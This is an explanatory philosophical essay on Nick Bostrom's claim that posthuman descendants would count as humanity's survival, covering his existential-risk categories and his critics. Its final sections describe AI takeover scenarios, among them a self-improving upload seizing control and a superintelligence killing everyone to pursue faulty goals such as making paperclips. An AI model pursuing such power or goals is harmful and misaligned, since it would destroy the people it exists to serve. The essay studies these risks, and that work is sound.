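# Nick Bostrom's view that posthuman descendants count as humanity's survival

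## What does Bostrom mean by "posthuman" and by "humanity"?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. He writes about the long-term future of intelligent life and the disasters that could end it.

Much of Bostrom's early work belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the premise that the human species in its present form is an early phase of our development. The usual means of overcoming these limits is enhancement, which uses technology to raise a person's capacities rather than to cure disease. Enhancement would include a drug that gives a healthy person a better memory than anyone has ever had, but not one that restores a failing memory. Bostrom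 calls writers who oppose altering human nature in this way bioconservatives.

Uploading would go further by transferring a mind from living tissue to a computer that reproduces its brain's processes. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) describes four steps: scanning a brain in fine detail, perhaps by slicing preserved tissue under an array of microscopes; reconstructing the network of neurons from the images; combining that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves; and running the result on a powerful computer. The uploaded mind could control a robot body or live in a virtual world.

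If enough of our descendants took such steps, there might one day be no *Homo sapiens* left. Whether humanity would then have died out depends on whether the word "humanity" includes those descendants.

### Posthuman beings

In the FAQ Bostrom described posthumans loosely, as possible future beings whose capacities so far exceed ours that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". He later gave a more exact definition. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity far above the maximum that any present human being can reach without new technology. The general capacities on his list are:

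- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as the understanding of music, humor or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

A being needs only one of these capacities to be posthuman. Suppose a woman's yearly risk of death stayed at the level of a 20-year-old's. By Bostrom's figure, her life expectancy would be about a thousand years. If she also stayed healthy and active for most of that time, she would be posthuman, even with an ordinary intellect and ordinary moods. She could still have children with unenhanced people, so a biologist would have no reason to place her outside *Homo sapiens*. Conversely, a population that drifted genetically until it could no longer interbreed with us, but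 kept our lifespans and minds, would be a new species with no posthuman members.

So "posthuman" describes a level of capacity and has no fixed relation to species. It isn't a term of praise either, since Bostrom grants that some posthuman "modes of being" (sets of capacities and other general conditions of a life) would be wretched, just as some human ones are. He also says he has some sympathy with people who think the word confuses more than it clarifies. His own usage gives them a little support, because in the 2009 essay a "posthuman condition" is a state of society, which he notes could come about without any direct modification of human nature.

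An earlier note ties the term more closely to us. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, uses "posthumanity" for a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* the beings who might become posthuman are "us, or our descendants". Either way posthumans would come from the people now alive, by change or by descent. (The FAQ also admits wholly synthetic artificial intelligences as posthumans, and it is less obvious that we could become those.)

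### Disaster as the failure to become posthuman

Bostrom also introduced existential risk in the 2002 paper. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover.

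He divided existential disasters into four classes, with T. S. Eliot's line about the end of the world in mind:

- *Bangs.* Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate.
- *Crunches.* Human life goes on in some form, but humankind permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity.
- *Shrieks.* Some form of posthumanity comes about, but only within a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
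- *Whimpers.* A posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, slowly and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or nearly vanished.

The second class makes it a disaster by definition for people to stay human forever because they have no way to become something else. If ordinary human beings lived in peace and prosperity until the sun made Earth uninhabitable, but never gained a posthuman capacity because the technology was too hard to develop, that would be a crunch, even without tyranny or collapse. Bostrom lists this kind of "technological arrest" as a possible cause, along with a world government that stops progress.

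Bostrom argued that civilization and technology do not deserve the blame for creating existential risks. Under his definition, failing to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster, so without technology we would have no chance of avoiding one. This is correct as a remark about the definition, but it gives no reason for regret to someone who would welcome a billion years of contented human life. That person can reply that the word "disaster" now covers some things that are not bad. Crunches played only a small part in the paper, however, and Bostrom thought them much less probable than bangs.

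### From posthumanity to technological maturity

Eleven years later the word "posthumanity" had gone from the classification. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could bring Earth-originating intelligent life to a premature end, or could permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. The new classes are:

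- *Human extinction.* Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation.* Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- *Flawed realization.* Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that irremediably forfeits most of the value that was possible.
- *Subsequent ruination.* Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

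A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It could presumably colonize space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and run emulations of whole brains. Bostrom's 2002 classes of existential risk do not map neatly onto his later ones. Conquest by aliens and a wasteful race to colonize space were both whimpers in 2002. Conquest by aliens now falls under subsequent ruination, while the race is a flawed realization because the flaw is already there when the civilization reaches maturity.

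The larger change is that Bostrom measured success in 2002 by what sort of beings we become, and in 2013 by what our civilization is able to do. In a note to the 2013 paper, he explains that a mature civilization need not use its technologies, so long as it could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it chose. The peaceful world in which enhancement proves too hard is still an existential catastrophe, though it now counts as permanent stagnation. But a civilization that has every means of enhancement within reach and declines them has not stagnated under the 2013 wording. The 2002 wording leaves it unclear whether people who freely leave a potential unused have thwarted it.

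They might still have ended in a flawed realization, if by remaining human they gave up most of the value open to them, but showing this would take an argument about value. Bostrom says that the first two classes are defined by purely descriptive criteria, whereas the last two are normative, and that people are likely to disagree about how to evaluate some cases, including fundamental transformations of human nature. (The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether the whole concept could be defined in more purely descriptive terms.) Bostrom accordingly says only that a permanent bar to such transformation "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". A bar that stopped technology short of maturity would be an existential catastrophe by definition, but the argument about value would be needed to show that a bar on using technology a civilization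 already had was one too.

The definitions of all four classes use the word "humanity", which the 2013 paper defines explicitly and the earlier one did not. Bostrom uses it to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life", not the biological species *Homo sapiens*, because the boundary of a species need not coincide with what we have reason to value. In a note, he defines "intelligent" as "capable of developing language, science, technology, and cumulative culture".

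Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, asks whether it would be an existential disaster if a volcanic winter killed every human being but spared the chimpanzees, which are surely intelligent in some sense. This is a fair question about the 2002 wording, which leaves "intelligent" undefined. Under the 2013 wording, chimpanzees do not count as intelligent because they show no capacity for science.

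These definitions imply that posthuman descendants count as humanity's survival. If humanity is Earth-originating intelligent life, it includes any descendants of ours who had posthuman capacities and could still develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. As long as they existed, humanity would not be extinct, whatever had happened to *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom does not state this in those words. He comes closest in 2013, when he writes that changing until we no longer belonged to the species "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". In a note to the 2009 essay, he also allows that the end of the human species might not be an existential disaster if we had by then developed new forms of intelligent life that carried on what we valued in the old one.

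Both remarks are about whether the change would be bad, while the definitions determine only whether it would be extinction. These questions can have different answers. If our descendants had brilliant science but miserable lives, humanity would have survived, but in a flawed realization.

### A new species on an empty Earth

One case in the 2013 paper is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition of humanity. Human beings die out, and another intelligent species evolves during the billion or so years for which Earth may remain habitable. This species has language, science, technology and a cumulative culture, and it originated on Earth, so it literally meets the definition. Yet Bostrom describes it as filling "the niche vacated by an extinct humanity", and he classes every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, including relatively benign ones.

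He may have slipped back into the everyday sense of the word. A more charitable reading is that the gap in time matters. Earth would have no intelligent life between our death and the rise of the newcomers, so Earth-originating intelligent life would have gone extinct, and what came later would be a second instance of it. Bostrom's remarks on the great apes fit this reading. He says that a "recrudescence" of intelligent life is less likely if the catastrophe kills them too, which implies that apes are a possible source of intelligent life and not already a case of it.

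But the gap can't fully explain why the second species doesn't count as humanity's survival. Suppose that species evolved from apes while we were still here, and a thousand years later a disease killed all of us but left them unharmed. Intelligent life on Earth would have continued without interruption. If humanity would still have died out, as Bostrom would very likely agree, then the second species doesn't count because it didn't descend from us.

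Several passages suggest Bostrom assumes that the posthumans he counts as humanity are descended from humans. To estimate the loss from an existential catastrophe, he asks "how many descendants we could have in total". In the 2009 essay, he distinguishes two ways the human species could end, by turning into something else or by dying out with no "meaningful replacement or continuation". He calls the product of the first a "transformed continuant" of the species. Later in the essay he writes that if humanity goes extinct, "it stays extinct". He explains that another intelligent species might evolve to take humanity's place, but that its fate would not strictly be part of the future of humanity.

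Bostrom's stated worry about the newcomers in 2013 is instead that nothing guarantees they would have the qualities we have reason to value. But nothing guarantees this of our own distant descendants either, so the worry cannot explain why they would be humanity and the newcomers would not. Descent looks like a separate condition, which Bostrom relies on but leaves out of his definition. Posthuman descendants meet this condition whether or not he intended it, though descent would have to be understood broadly, since an upload has no biological parents.

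In what Torres calls the "problem of good extinction", the new species descends from us. Over millions of years, natural selection turns *Homo sapiens* into *Gedanken experimentus*, a species wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than ours. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, though it has not died out in the ordinary sense. If an existential risk is a threat to the existence of our species, this good outcome is an existential catastrophe.

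The objection applies to some wordings but not others. It applies to the one Torres found on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which referred to threats to "our entire species". As Torres says in a note, it does not apply to Bostrom's main definition, because *Gedanken experimentus* is Earth-originating intelligent life with its potential intact. Torres does think that Bostrom also "gestures" at the species wording, both in 2002, when he writes that an existential risk is one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled", and in the abstract of the 2013 paper. The charge is arguable for the 2002 sentence, which does sound like a statement about the species, though a page earlier Bostrom had explained that a global risk affects the whole of humankind "(and our successors)". The charge is wrong for the 2013 paper, because the abstract refers to the future of "humanity"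 and the paper goes on to define that word broadly.

Torres raises the opposite problem for the main definition. In Torres's scenario, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist, and the upload copies itself. The copies make themselves superintelligent, destroy the human race, then colonize the cosmos and live happily. By the definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished, "even though our species – indeed, our entire lineage – has been violently destroyed". A defender of Bostrom could answer that a future built on fanatical beliefs is not the "desirable development" in the 2013 definition. But that answer works only if the successors' lives are poor, because the definition doesn't count the murder of everyone alive as an existential catastrophe when the lives that follow are excellent.

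As a tentative fix, Torres proposes that the group at risk should be our current population or "any future population that we care about". This gives the verdict most people would want in both stories, but it does so by making who has to survive depend on whom we care about. Two people who agreed on every fact about the distant future could then disagree about whether the relevant population still existed. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, they could agree that humanity had survived and disagree about whether it had realized its potential.

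## Why does Bostrom think that leaving our species need not be a loss?

Bostrom thinks that membership of *Homo sapiens* is not itself what makes our future worth protecting, so a definition of humanity that ignores species fits his view. Between 2003 and 2013 he gave four arguments that our descendants could leave the species without losing anything that matters.

### Biological species and what we value

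The argument in the 2013 paper takes up one short paragraph. Spelled out, with a first premise that Bostrom leaves unstated, it runs:

1. The end of humanity would be a catastrophe because we would lose what we have reason to value.
2. We have no reason to think that the biological criteria for a species, such as the ability to interbreed, track what we have reason to value.
3. So our descendants could stop meeting those criteria without any catastrophe. Whether the change was good or bad would depend on what they became.
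4. Some changes of this kind might be very desirable, so a permanent bar on all of them might itself be a catastrophe.

The second premise is easier to judge once we know the criteria for a species. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, lists three that most accounts share: common ancestry, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. Suppose gene editing protected people against hundreds of diseases but left them unable to have children with anyone unedited. They would be a new species by the interbreeding criterion, yet they could have the same friendships, jokes and ambitions as before.

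The philosopher Tim Lewens supports the premise on biological grounds. In a passage quoted in Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, he argues that the only respectable biological notion of human nature is a very permissive one, covering whatever traits the species reliably shows. Those traits have changed throughout our history, and the notion offers no ethical guidance. Vaccari points out that this doesn't help enthusiasts for enhancement either, since a new mix of traits isn't better just because it is new.

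The bioethicist Leon Kass would reject the second premise. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Kass argues that each species has its own given nature, and that we owe ours particular respect because turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanize him, and turning him into more than a man might too. Bostrom replies that nature also gives us cancer, malaria and dementia, and that much murder, rape and genocide comes from human nature. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a trait is worth keeping because it is natural. Kass could reply that some parts of our nature are precious and easily damaged, but Bostrom already accepts that particular modifications could be debasing.

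Kass also predicts that technical mastery of human nature would inevitably turn people into contented cows, like the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that Huxley's citizens have stunted minds and ordinary lifespans, which makes them subhuman rather than posthuman. In 2005 he called the prediction exceedingly pessimistic and unsupported. His tone was softer in *Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom, 2008), where he says that we can conceive of futures in which Kass is right and others in which the opposite happens, and that nobody yet has the evidence to say which to expect.

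George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, whom Bostrom also quotes, fear a war between a posthuman species, which might see ordinary humans as savages fit for slavery or slaughter, and the humans, who might strike first. They therefore want the law to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. Bostrom replies that societies already contain people of very unequal abilities, and that laws and institutions keep them from killing one another. He notes that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could gang up on the shortest tenth but don't. He also expects a continuum of differently enhanced people rather than two separate camps.

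The comparison with height is weak, because being tall doesn't give anyone the power to overrule the law. Bostrom partly concedes this when he says that anyone who created a being able to take over the planet would have to make sure it had humane inclinations. But Annas and his colleagues object to a divided humanity, so their warning gives no reason to regret a change that everyone's descendants went through together, which is the case Bostrom describes in 2013. Rueda thinks a divided humanity is more likely, since large parts of the population would probably refuse to take part.

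### Values we may already have

If posthumans would care about things that mean nothing to us, it is hard to see why we should want them to exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, answers with a theory from the philosopher David Lewis:

1. Your values are exactly the things you would want to want, given perfect acquaintance with them and the clearest possible deliberation.
2. We are not perfectly acquainted with posthuman ways of living, and we do not deliberate perfectly.
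3. Some posthuman goods may be things we would want to want if we were and did.
4. So those goods may be among our values now, although we don't yet want them.

Vaccari borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Agar to explain the idea. Someone who likes music but has never heard Bach's Mass in B minor may already value it, if he would enjoy it once he knew it. Bostrom extends this to experiences that we lack the faculties to have. He concludes that transhumanists need not favor posthumans over humans, because they can favor humans by helping them realize ideals that may lie beyond the reach of human biology.

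Agar compares Bostrom to someone ready to buy a house without seeing it. He also objects, as Vaccari reports, that Bostrom's theory could commit us to values we have no reason to accept. Posthumans with a keen sense of smell might treasure the scent of dog excrement. It would be strange to call that one of our values today, and even stranger to alter our children so that they share it.

The music lover hears the Mass with the ears and tastes he already has, but the owner of the posthuman nose has new equipment and perhaps new wants. If our present values include whatever we would want after any alteration, they could include almost anything, because some possible alteration would make us want it. Bostrom needs a way to distinguish changes that acquaint someone with a good from changes that simply produce a different judge, and he doesn't supply one. Lewis's wording helps somewhat, because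 I could know exactly how much a smell would please me and still not want to desire it. But this only works if the person deliberating keeps something like my present standards.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar goes further and argues that some things are good only relative to a species. Rueda quotes him as saying that experiences "properly valued by members of one species may lack value" for members of another. Someone who became posthuman might then lose goods that only humans can have. Bostrom says in his 2008 paper on becoming posthuman that a person who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. That is true of people whose tastes have widened, but Agar worries about changes so great that the old tastes disappear.

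Still, Agar's observation seems to depend on kinds of mind rather than biological species. A woman who could expect a thousand years of good health could be posthuman and share nearly all our tastes. So could the gene-edited people who can't interbreed with us. Agar gives a reason to be wary of large changes to the mind, but it doesn't undermine the 2013 point about species.

Rueda raises a related difficulty, the "alignment problem" that we don't know whether posthumans would value what we value. Bostrom answers that we already value intelligence, long health and control over our emotions, so more of them would be good by our own standards. Rueda replies, using one of Bostrom's own comparisons, that if we stand to posthumans as chimpanzees stand to us, we can't say what posthumans would care about. This reply seems right about the more exotic possibilities. It is much weaker against the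 early steps, such as a better memory or a longer healthy life, because we have a fair idea of what we would be getting.

### The tribe in the valley

For most of the 2008 paper, Bostrom relies on the testimony of people who already have a capacity to a high degree. He argues that these people are the best judges of whether more of it is worth having, and that they usually want more. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. When offered a shorter life in perfect health, about 41% would give up no time, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. He also believes that musically gifted people are keener than others to become more musical, though his only evidence is anecdotes and personal observation.

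Bostrom admits that this case could be overturned. People can want things that are not valuable, and even if everyone thought it desirable to become posthuman, they could all be mistaken. A critic might, for example, find an error in the reasoning of very old people who want another healthy year.

Bostrom then argues for the same conclusion without relying on anyone's testimony. He calls the set of modes of being open to someone with present human capacities SH, and the set open to someone with posthuman capacities SP. His first premise is that SP is enormously larger, since it contains more possible life courses, thoughts, emotions and kinds of music. His second is that only a lack of imagination would lead anyone to suppose that SH contains all the best modes of being. He concludes that SP probably contains some very great values.

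He illustrates this with a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley and hardly thinks about what lies outside. A sage climbs the ridge and returns to describe plains, lakes, forests and the sea. Even before anyone explores it, the tribe could reasonably suppose that such a vast country holds great riches.

Bostrom agrees that some posthuman modes of being would be wretched. The size of SP gives us reason to think that it contains great goods, but little indication of how likely we are to reach them.

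Bostrom pictures one large space with human life in a corner of it, but Vaccari objects that there might instead be many separate worlds of experience, none of them wider or better than the rest. Even if Bostrom's picture is right, it doesn't show which changes we should pursue, because gills, wings and eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum all lie outside the human region. Greater capacities don't guarantee better lives either. Vaccari takes from Allen Buchanan and colleagues the case of Cynthia, whose great emotional intelligence could have made her a kind social worker, but who uses it to sell nonexistent properties to retirees. And since posthumanity would result from countless separate choices by people with different values, Vaccari thinks nobody can say what we would be agreeing to.

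Bostrom can accept much of this. He compares capacities to health and money, which normally improve a life but not always. He also never claims that all modes of being outside the human range are equally good. Vaccari disputes the claim that posthumanity will be better than humanity, whereas Bostrom argued in 2008 that some posthuman modes of being would be very good and that it could be good for most of us to enter one. A single good mode of being within our reach is enough to show that leaving the species need not be a loss. Vaccari's doubts matter more for the claim that a permanent bar on becoming posthuman would be a catastrophe, because that claim requires a decent chance of reaching a good mode of being.

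Bostrom considers the objection that what is good for us may be fixed by human ways of life. If so, becoming posthuman could not be good for humans, even if it might be good for posthumans to be posthuman. Similarly, it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, because a clover does well by flourishing as a clover.

Part of the worry is that the clover would no longer exist, which raises the separate question of whether a person could survive such a change. The rest of the worry, Bostrom says, treats people too much like plants. A clover "needs" water only in the sense that a clock "needs" winding, relative to a function. People have interests in a literal sense, which depend partly on what they care about or would care about under certain conditions. They also have no single function. A farmer may also be a singer and a mother, and being a farmer gives her no reason to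 remain one. In the same way, a human being has a reason to sleep, but that isn't a reason to avoid becoming a posthuman who doesn't need sleep.

Bostrom also considers two possible natural purposes for humans. One is spreading one's genes, which a man might do best by donating as much sperm as possible, but Bostrom knows of no moral philosopher who thinks this is what makes a life good. The other is Aristotle's idea that we exist to develop and use our reason, which posthumans could do better than we can. He allows that becoming posthuman may be bad for a few people because of commitments that are very important to them, such as a man's devotion to a wife who firmly wants him to stay human.

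These replies refute the comparison with plants, but they are weaker against Agar, who can say that some goods are relative to humans without claiming that humans have a function. When Bostrom appeals to what a person would care about under certain conditions, he is again relying on a dispositional theory of value, which still leaves open which changes to the person are allowed.

### Posthuman dignity

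In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* Bostrom separates two meanings of "dignity". One is moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The other is excellence or worthiness, which people have in very different degrees. His argument covers both:

1. Dignity depends on what a being is and what it has the potential to become, and not on its pedigree or causal origin.
2. Posthumans could have the qualities that give human beings moral status, and could be as admirable as the best of us or more so.
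3. So becoming posthuman need not involve a loss of dignity in either sense.

He supports this by arguing that we might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. We read, live in cities, call one another by telephone, know that the stars are clouds of gas, and live about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. Yet these changes have not taken away our moral status or made us generally base.

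Vaccari complains that Bostrom's "we" describes educated, wealthy people in rich countries. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's examples, but it doesn't weaken his argument, because people without these advantages have the same moral status as people with them. A more serious limitation is that the hunter-gatherers were also *Homo sapiens*, so the comparison shows that dignity can survive a great increase in what people can do, but not that it can survive a change of species.

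The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks that change is the one that matters. He holds that some essential quality, "Factor X", entitles every member of the human race to a higher moral status than the rest of nature, and he warns that giving up this idea is dangerous. Bostrom interprets this as a fear that if enhanced people gained moral status, others, such as infants or the mentally disabled, would lose it. He finds no evidence that one group's gain in status requires another's loss. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it away from anyone else.

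But all of those people were human, so Fukuyama could say that the extensions only applied his rule more consistently. Bostrom also leaves cases such as late-stage Alzheimer's patients to be decided separately, although a standard based on what a being is looks most dangerous when applied to them. Two suggestions that Vaccari cites would help Bostrom. Wilson argues that moral status depends on passing a threshold, so a being far above it has no more status than one just over it. This would protect ordinary people from being outranked, though not those who fall below the threshold. Tobey thinks Factor X is best understood as a set of linked human capacities. If so, descendants who kept those capacities would have Factor X whatever their species.

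*Dignity and Enhancement* is about dignity as excellence. In it, Bostrom draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associates dignity with composure, restraint and a quiet defiance of the world. Bostrom thinks that enhanced self-control could increase dignity and that some changes to our emotions could destroy it. At the end, he imagines a "plastic world" whose inhabitants can reshape themselves and their surroundings at will. They would have a "dignity of the strong", which consists in restraining themselves when little else restrains them.

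In *Commentary on Bostrom* (The New Atlantis, 2008), Charles Rubin replies that Kolnai would have found no dignity there at all. For Kolnai, dignity lies in how we bear what we did not choose. Rubin adds that when kings and conquerors showed mercy, they felt outside pressures such as religious duty or the thought that their luck might turn. He sees no reason to expect restraint from beings who feel no such pressures.

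Rubin overstates how free the inhabitants would be. Bostrom says they would still face limits set by other people's choices, since nobody can simply decide to be loved or admired. Rubin's doubt about their motives is harder to answer, because Bostrom says only that they could choose restraint. But the plastic world is the most extreme posthuman possibility, and people who lived for a thousand years would still have to endure many things they had not chosen.

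### From no loss to survival

Even if all four arguments succeed, they show only that leaving our species need not be a loss, and something can end without anyone being worse off. If the tribe moved out to the plains and prospered, the village would be gone even though the villagers had lost nothing.

An argument about dignity cannot settle who counts as humanity's continuation, because our successors could be good without being humanity. Suppose a disease killed every human being, and beings from another star later settled on Earth. They could have dignity in both of Bostrom's senses and better modes of being than ours, but they still would not count as humanity's survival. Bostrom himself relies on descent when he treats a new intelligent species on an empty Earth as something other than humanity. This is consistent with his view that pedigree is irrelevant to dignity, since a neighbor's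 child has the same moral status as yours without being your descendant.

Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life because, as he remarked in 2013, the concept of a species doesn't track what we have reason to value. The same objection applies to his own definition, since he also says that intelligence is not sufficient for desirable development.

He can reasonably defend a broad definition on the grounds that one that is too narrow would count some excellent futures as extinction. A definition that is too broad does less harm, because a bad future can still be classed as a flawed realization. But then "humanity has survived" means little more than that the outcome isn't classed as extinction, and people who hope humanity will survive usually hope for more.

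Rueda counts the same event as human extinction. A species is extinct when its last member dies, so if enhancement turned everyone's descendants into a new species, humans would be extinct, even if nobody had died early. Rueda asks whether we might have a duty to bring this about. If each posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human one, a smaller posthuman population could have more well-being in total, and a strict utilitarian might have to accept sacrificing our species for a better one. Rueda rejects the duty, partly because the transition could fracture society and because existing people and animals would bear the burdens for the sake of posthumans who might never exist. Bostrom and Rueda could agree on the biology and on how good posthuman lives would be, and still disagree about whether humanity had survived.

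In *Humanity: Constitution, Value, and Extinction* (2024), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that what we take humanity to be is closely linked to what we value about it. That would connect the two questions, but only for someone who had already said what is valuable about humanity. Bostrom declines to settle basic disputes about value in his 2013 paper.

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a "vast project" shared by the human race. The project includes the search for a more just society, for knowledge and for art, as well as our hopes for our grandchildren. Adams thinks the connection between future people and the human past matters in its own right, apart from how well those people live. On this view, posthumans who inherited the project and carried it on could be humanity's continuation whatever their species, while settlers from another star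 would not be, at least if they arrived with projects of their own.

Bostrom quotes Adams only to show that non-utilitarians also have reason to prevent existential catastrophe. He never makes continuity a condition of survival. Doing so would give him a reason to care about descent, but he would also have to say how much of the project our descendants could abandon while still carrying it on.

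## Which successors would not count, and could AI be one that does?

Our descendants could carry on humanity in Bostrom's sense and still waste most of the future's value, an outcome he calls "flawed realization". He describes several ways this could happen.

### Successors without consciousness

In one of Bostrom's 2013 examples, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but the machines have no conscious experience. Their civilization might be very rich and capable, yet "in a relevant sense uninhabited", because arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

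The "arguably" is reasonable, since not everyone agrees that a worthwhile successor has to be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose that if a worsening climate or incurable viruses threatened to wipe us out, we should prepare humanoid robots to carry on our best qualities. They want these successors to be "sentient (conscious) or rational", so a rational machine that wasn't conscious could qualify. They suggest that even unconscious successors could preserve our knowledge as a gift for any extraterrestrials who came to Earth.

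*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, points out that some theories of well-being treat knowledge, achievement and relationships as good for us apart from how they feel. It then asks how many of us would accept extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even with encyclopedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at the piano. Few people would, which is good evidence that we don't value such a life for ourselves. The gift to extraterrestrials doesn't show that the unconscious heirs' lives have value either, because the gift's value would come from the visitors who enjoyed it.

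Bostrom requires more than consciousness. He also counts a future as a flawed realization if it contains vast numbers of minds far less happy than they could have been, or vast numbers of very happy minds but with "some other crucial ingredient" missing, which he doesn't specify.

### One mind in charge

An upload could be conscious and descended from us, yet still ruin the future. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom supposes that uploading arrives before human-level artificial intelligence, and that someone improves an upload by speeding it up, giving it more hardware or streamlining its design. The improved upload then makes itself smarter still, and each version is better than the last at designing the next. If this happened quickly, one upload could become superhumanly intelligent while everyone else stayed roughly as they were. It could then stop anyone else from uploading and arrange the world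 to suit itself.

Bostrom classes this as a "shriek" because it would realize only a small part of what posthumanity could have been. He says much the same about a scenario in which a small group controls the first superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) and gives it their own peculiar values.

### Competition that wears away what we value

Successors could also fail without anyone seizing power. An appendix to the 2002 paper outlines how, in eleven steps that Bostrom offers as a suggestive story and not a proof. Condensed, they run:

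1. Evolution doesn't always lead to more complex creatures. The fact that it led to us is weak evidence, because only a planet where this had happened would have anyone on it to notice.
2. Human beings now evolve slowly, mainly because a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so.
3. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also redesign themselves in advance to suit the competition they expected, so they could evolve much faster.
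4. The activities that pay best may not be the ones we value. Agents who spent some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" would be at a disadvantage. We play because play was useful to our ancestors, but the useful activities of the future might not even involve consciousness.
5. If property rights were almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists would keep what they had while their share of the total shrank. Otherwise they might die out.
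6. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies that didn't do this would eventually outcompete it.
7. The only way out may therefore be a "singleton", a world order with a single independent agent at the highest level.

A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could contain many different groups and ways of life.

Much of this depends on property rights. If distant colonies found it easier to defend their territory than to take someone else's, hobbyists might survive without a singleton. Bostrom thinks rights would be hard to enforce over cosmic distances, but he gives no argument about whether defense would be easier than attack.

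A singleton is also a risky remedy. The upload that takes over the world is a singleton too, so having one helps only if it has the right goals. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom accepts that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole population could lead to permanent stagnation or a repressive flawed realization.

### How much of the future is digital

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, make up nearly all of the future that Bostrom hopes to protect. He gives three lower bounds for its size in 2013:

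- *Biological humans on Earth.* If a billion people can live here at a time for another billion years, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length.
- *Biological humans across the accessible universe.* If one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years, the total is about 10³⁴ years of life.
- *Minds on computers.* If a star can power 10⁴² operations per second for five billion years, and a human brain performs 10¹⁷ per second, the total is about 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² ordinary lives.

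On these assumptions, the computers around one star could support about 5 × 10³⁴ years of life, which is more than all the biological humans in the second estimate would live in total.

Bostrom presents the larger figures as estimates of how many descendants we could have, so he clearly counts digital minds as part of humanity's future. The last estimate is measured in years of life for emulated human brains, so it is less clear whether he would count minds that were artificial from the start. But he says in a note that a civilization of superintelligent machines could be technologically mature.

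The figure of 10⁵⁴ is only as good as the assumption that emulated brains are conscious. If they aren't, it describes an uninhabited future.

If they are, staying biological looks worse on these figures than Bostrom says. For simplicity, he assumes the value of lives adds up. On that assumption, a civilization that filled the accessible universe with biological humans but never made a digital mind would realize about one part in 10²⁰ of what was possible, which looks like a flawed realization by his definition. He doesn't draw this conclusion, and he says his assumptions could be relaxed.

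### An AI that kills everyone

If an AI killed every human and then built a great civilization, humanity would have survived on a literal reading of the 2013 definition, because the AI originated on Earth and is intelligent in Bostrom's sense. If the AI were unconscious, the outcome would be a flawed realization, like the uninhabited civilization of machines.

Torres (2023) reaches a similar verdict in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* by separating three kinds of extinction. In *terminal extinction*, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In *final extinction*, it also leaves no successors. In *normative extinction*, it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. If an AI killed us all to make as many paperclips as possible, that would be terminal but not final extinction, because the AI would be our successor. It would also be normative extinction,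 because a universe of paperclips contains nothing of value.

Bostrom's examples don't settle whether such an AI is a survivor. In 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. In the bang, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He defines a bang as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, so he evidently didn't count the calculator as a survivor. In the shriek, the superintelligence takes over and pursues its faulty goals. Perhaps he meant that it is a bang if the AI kills us and a shriek if it only rules us, but he doesn't say so.

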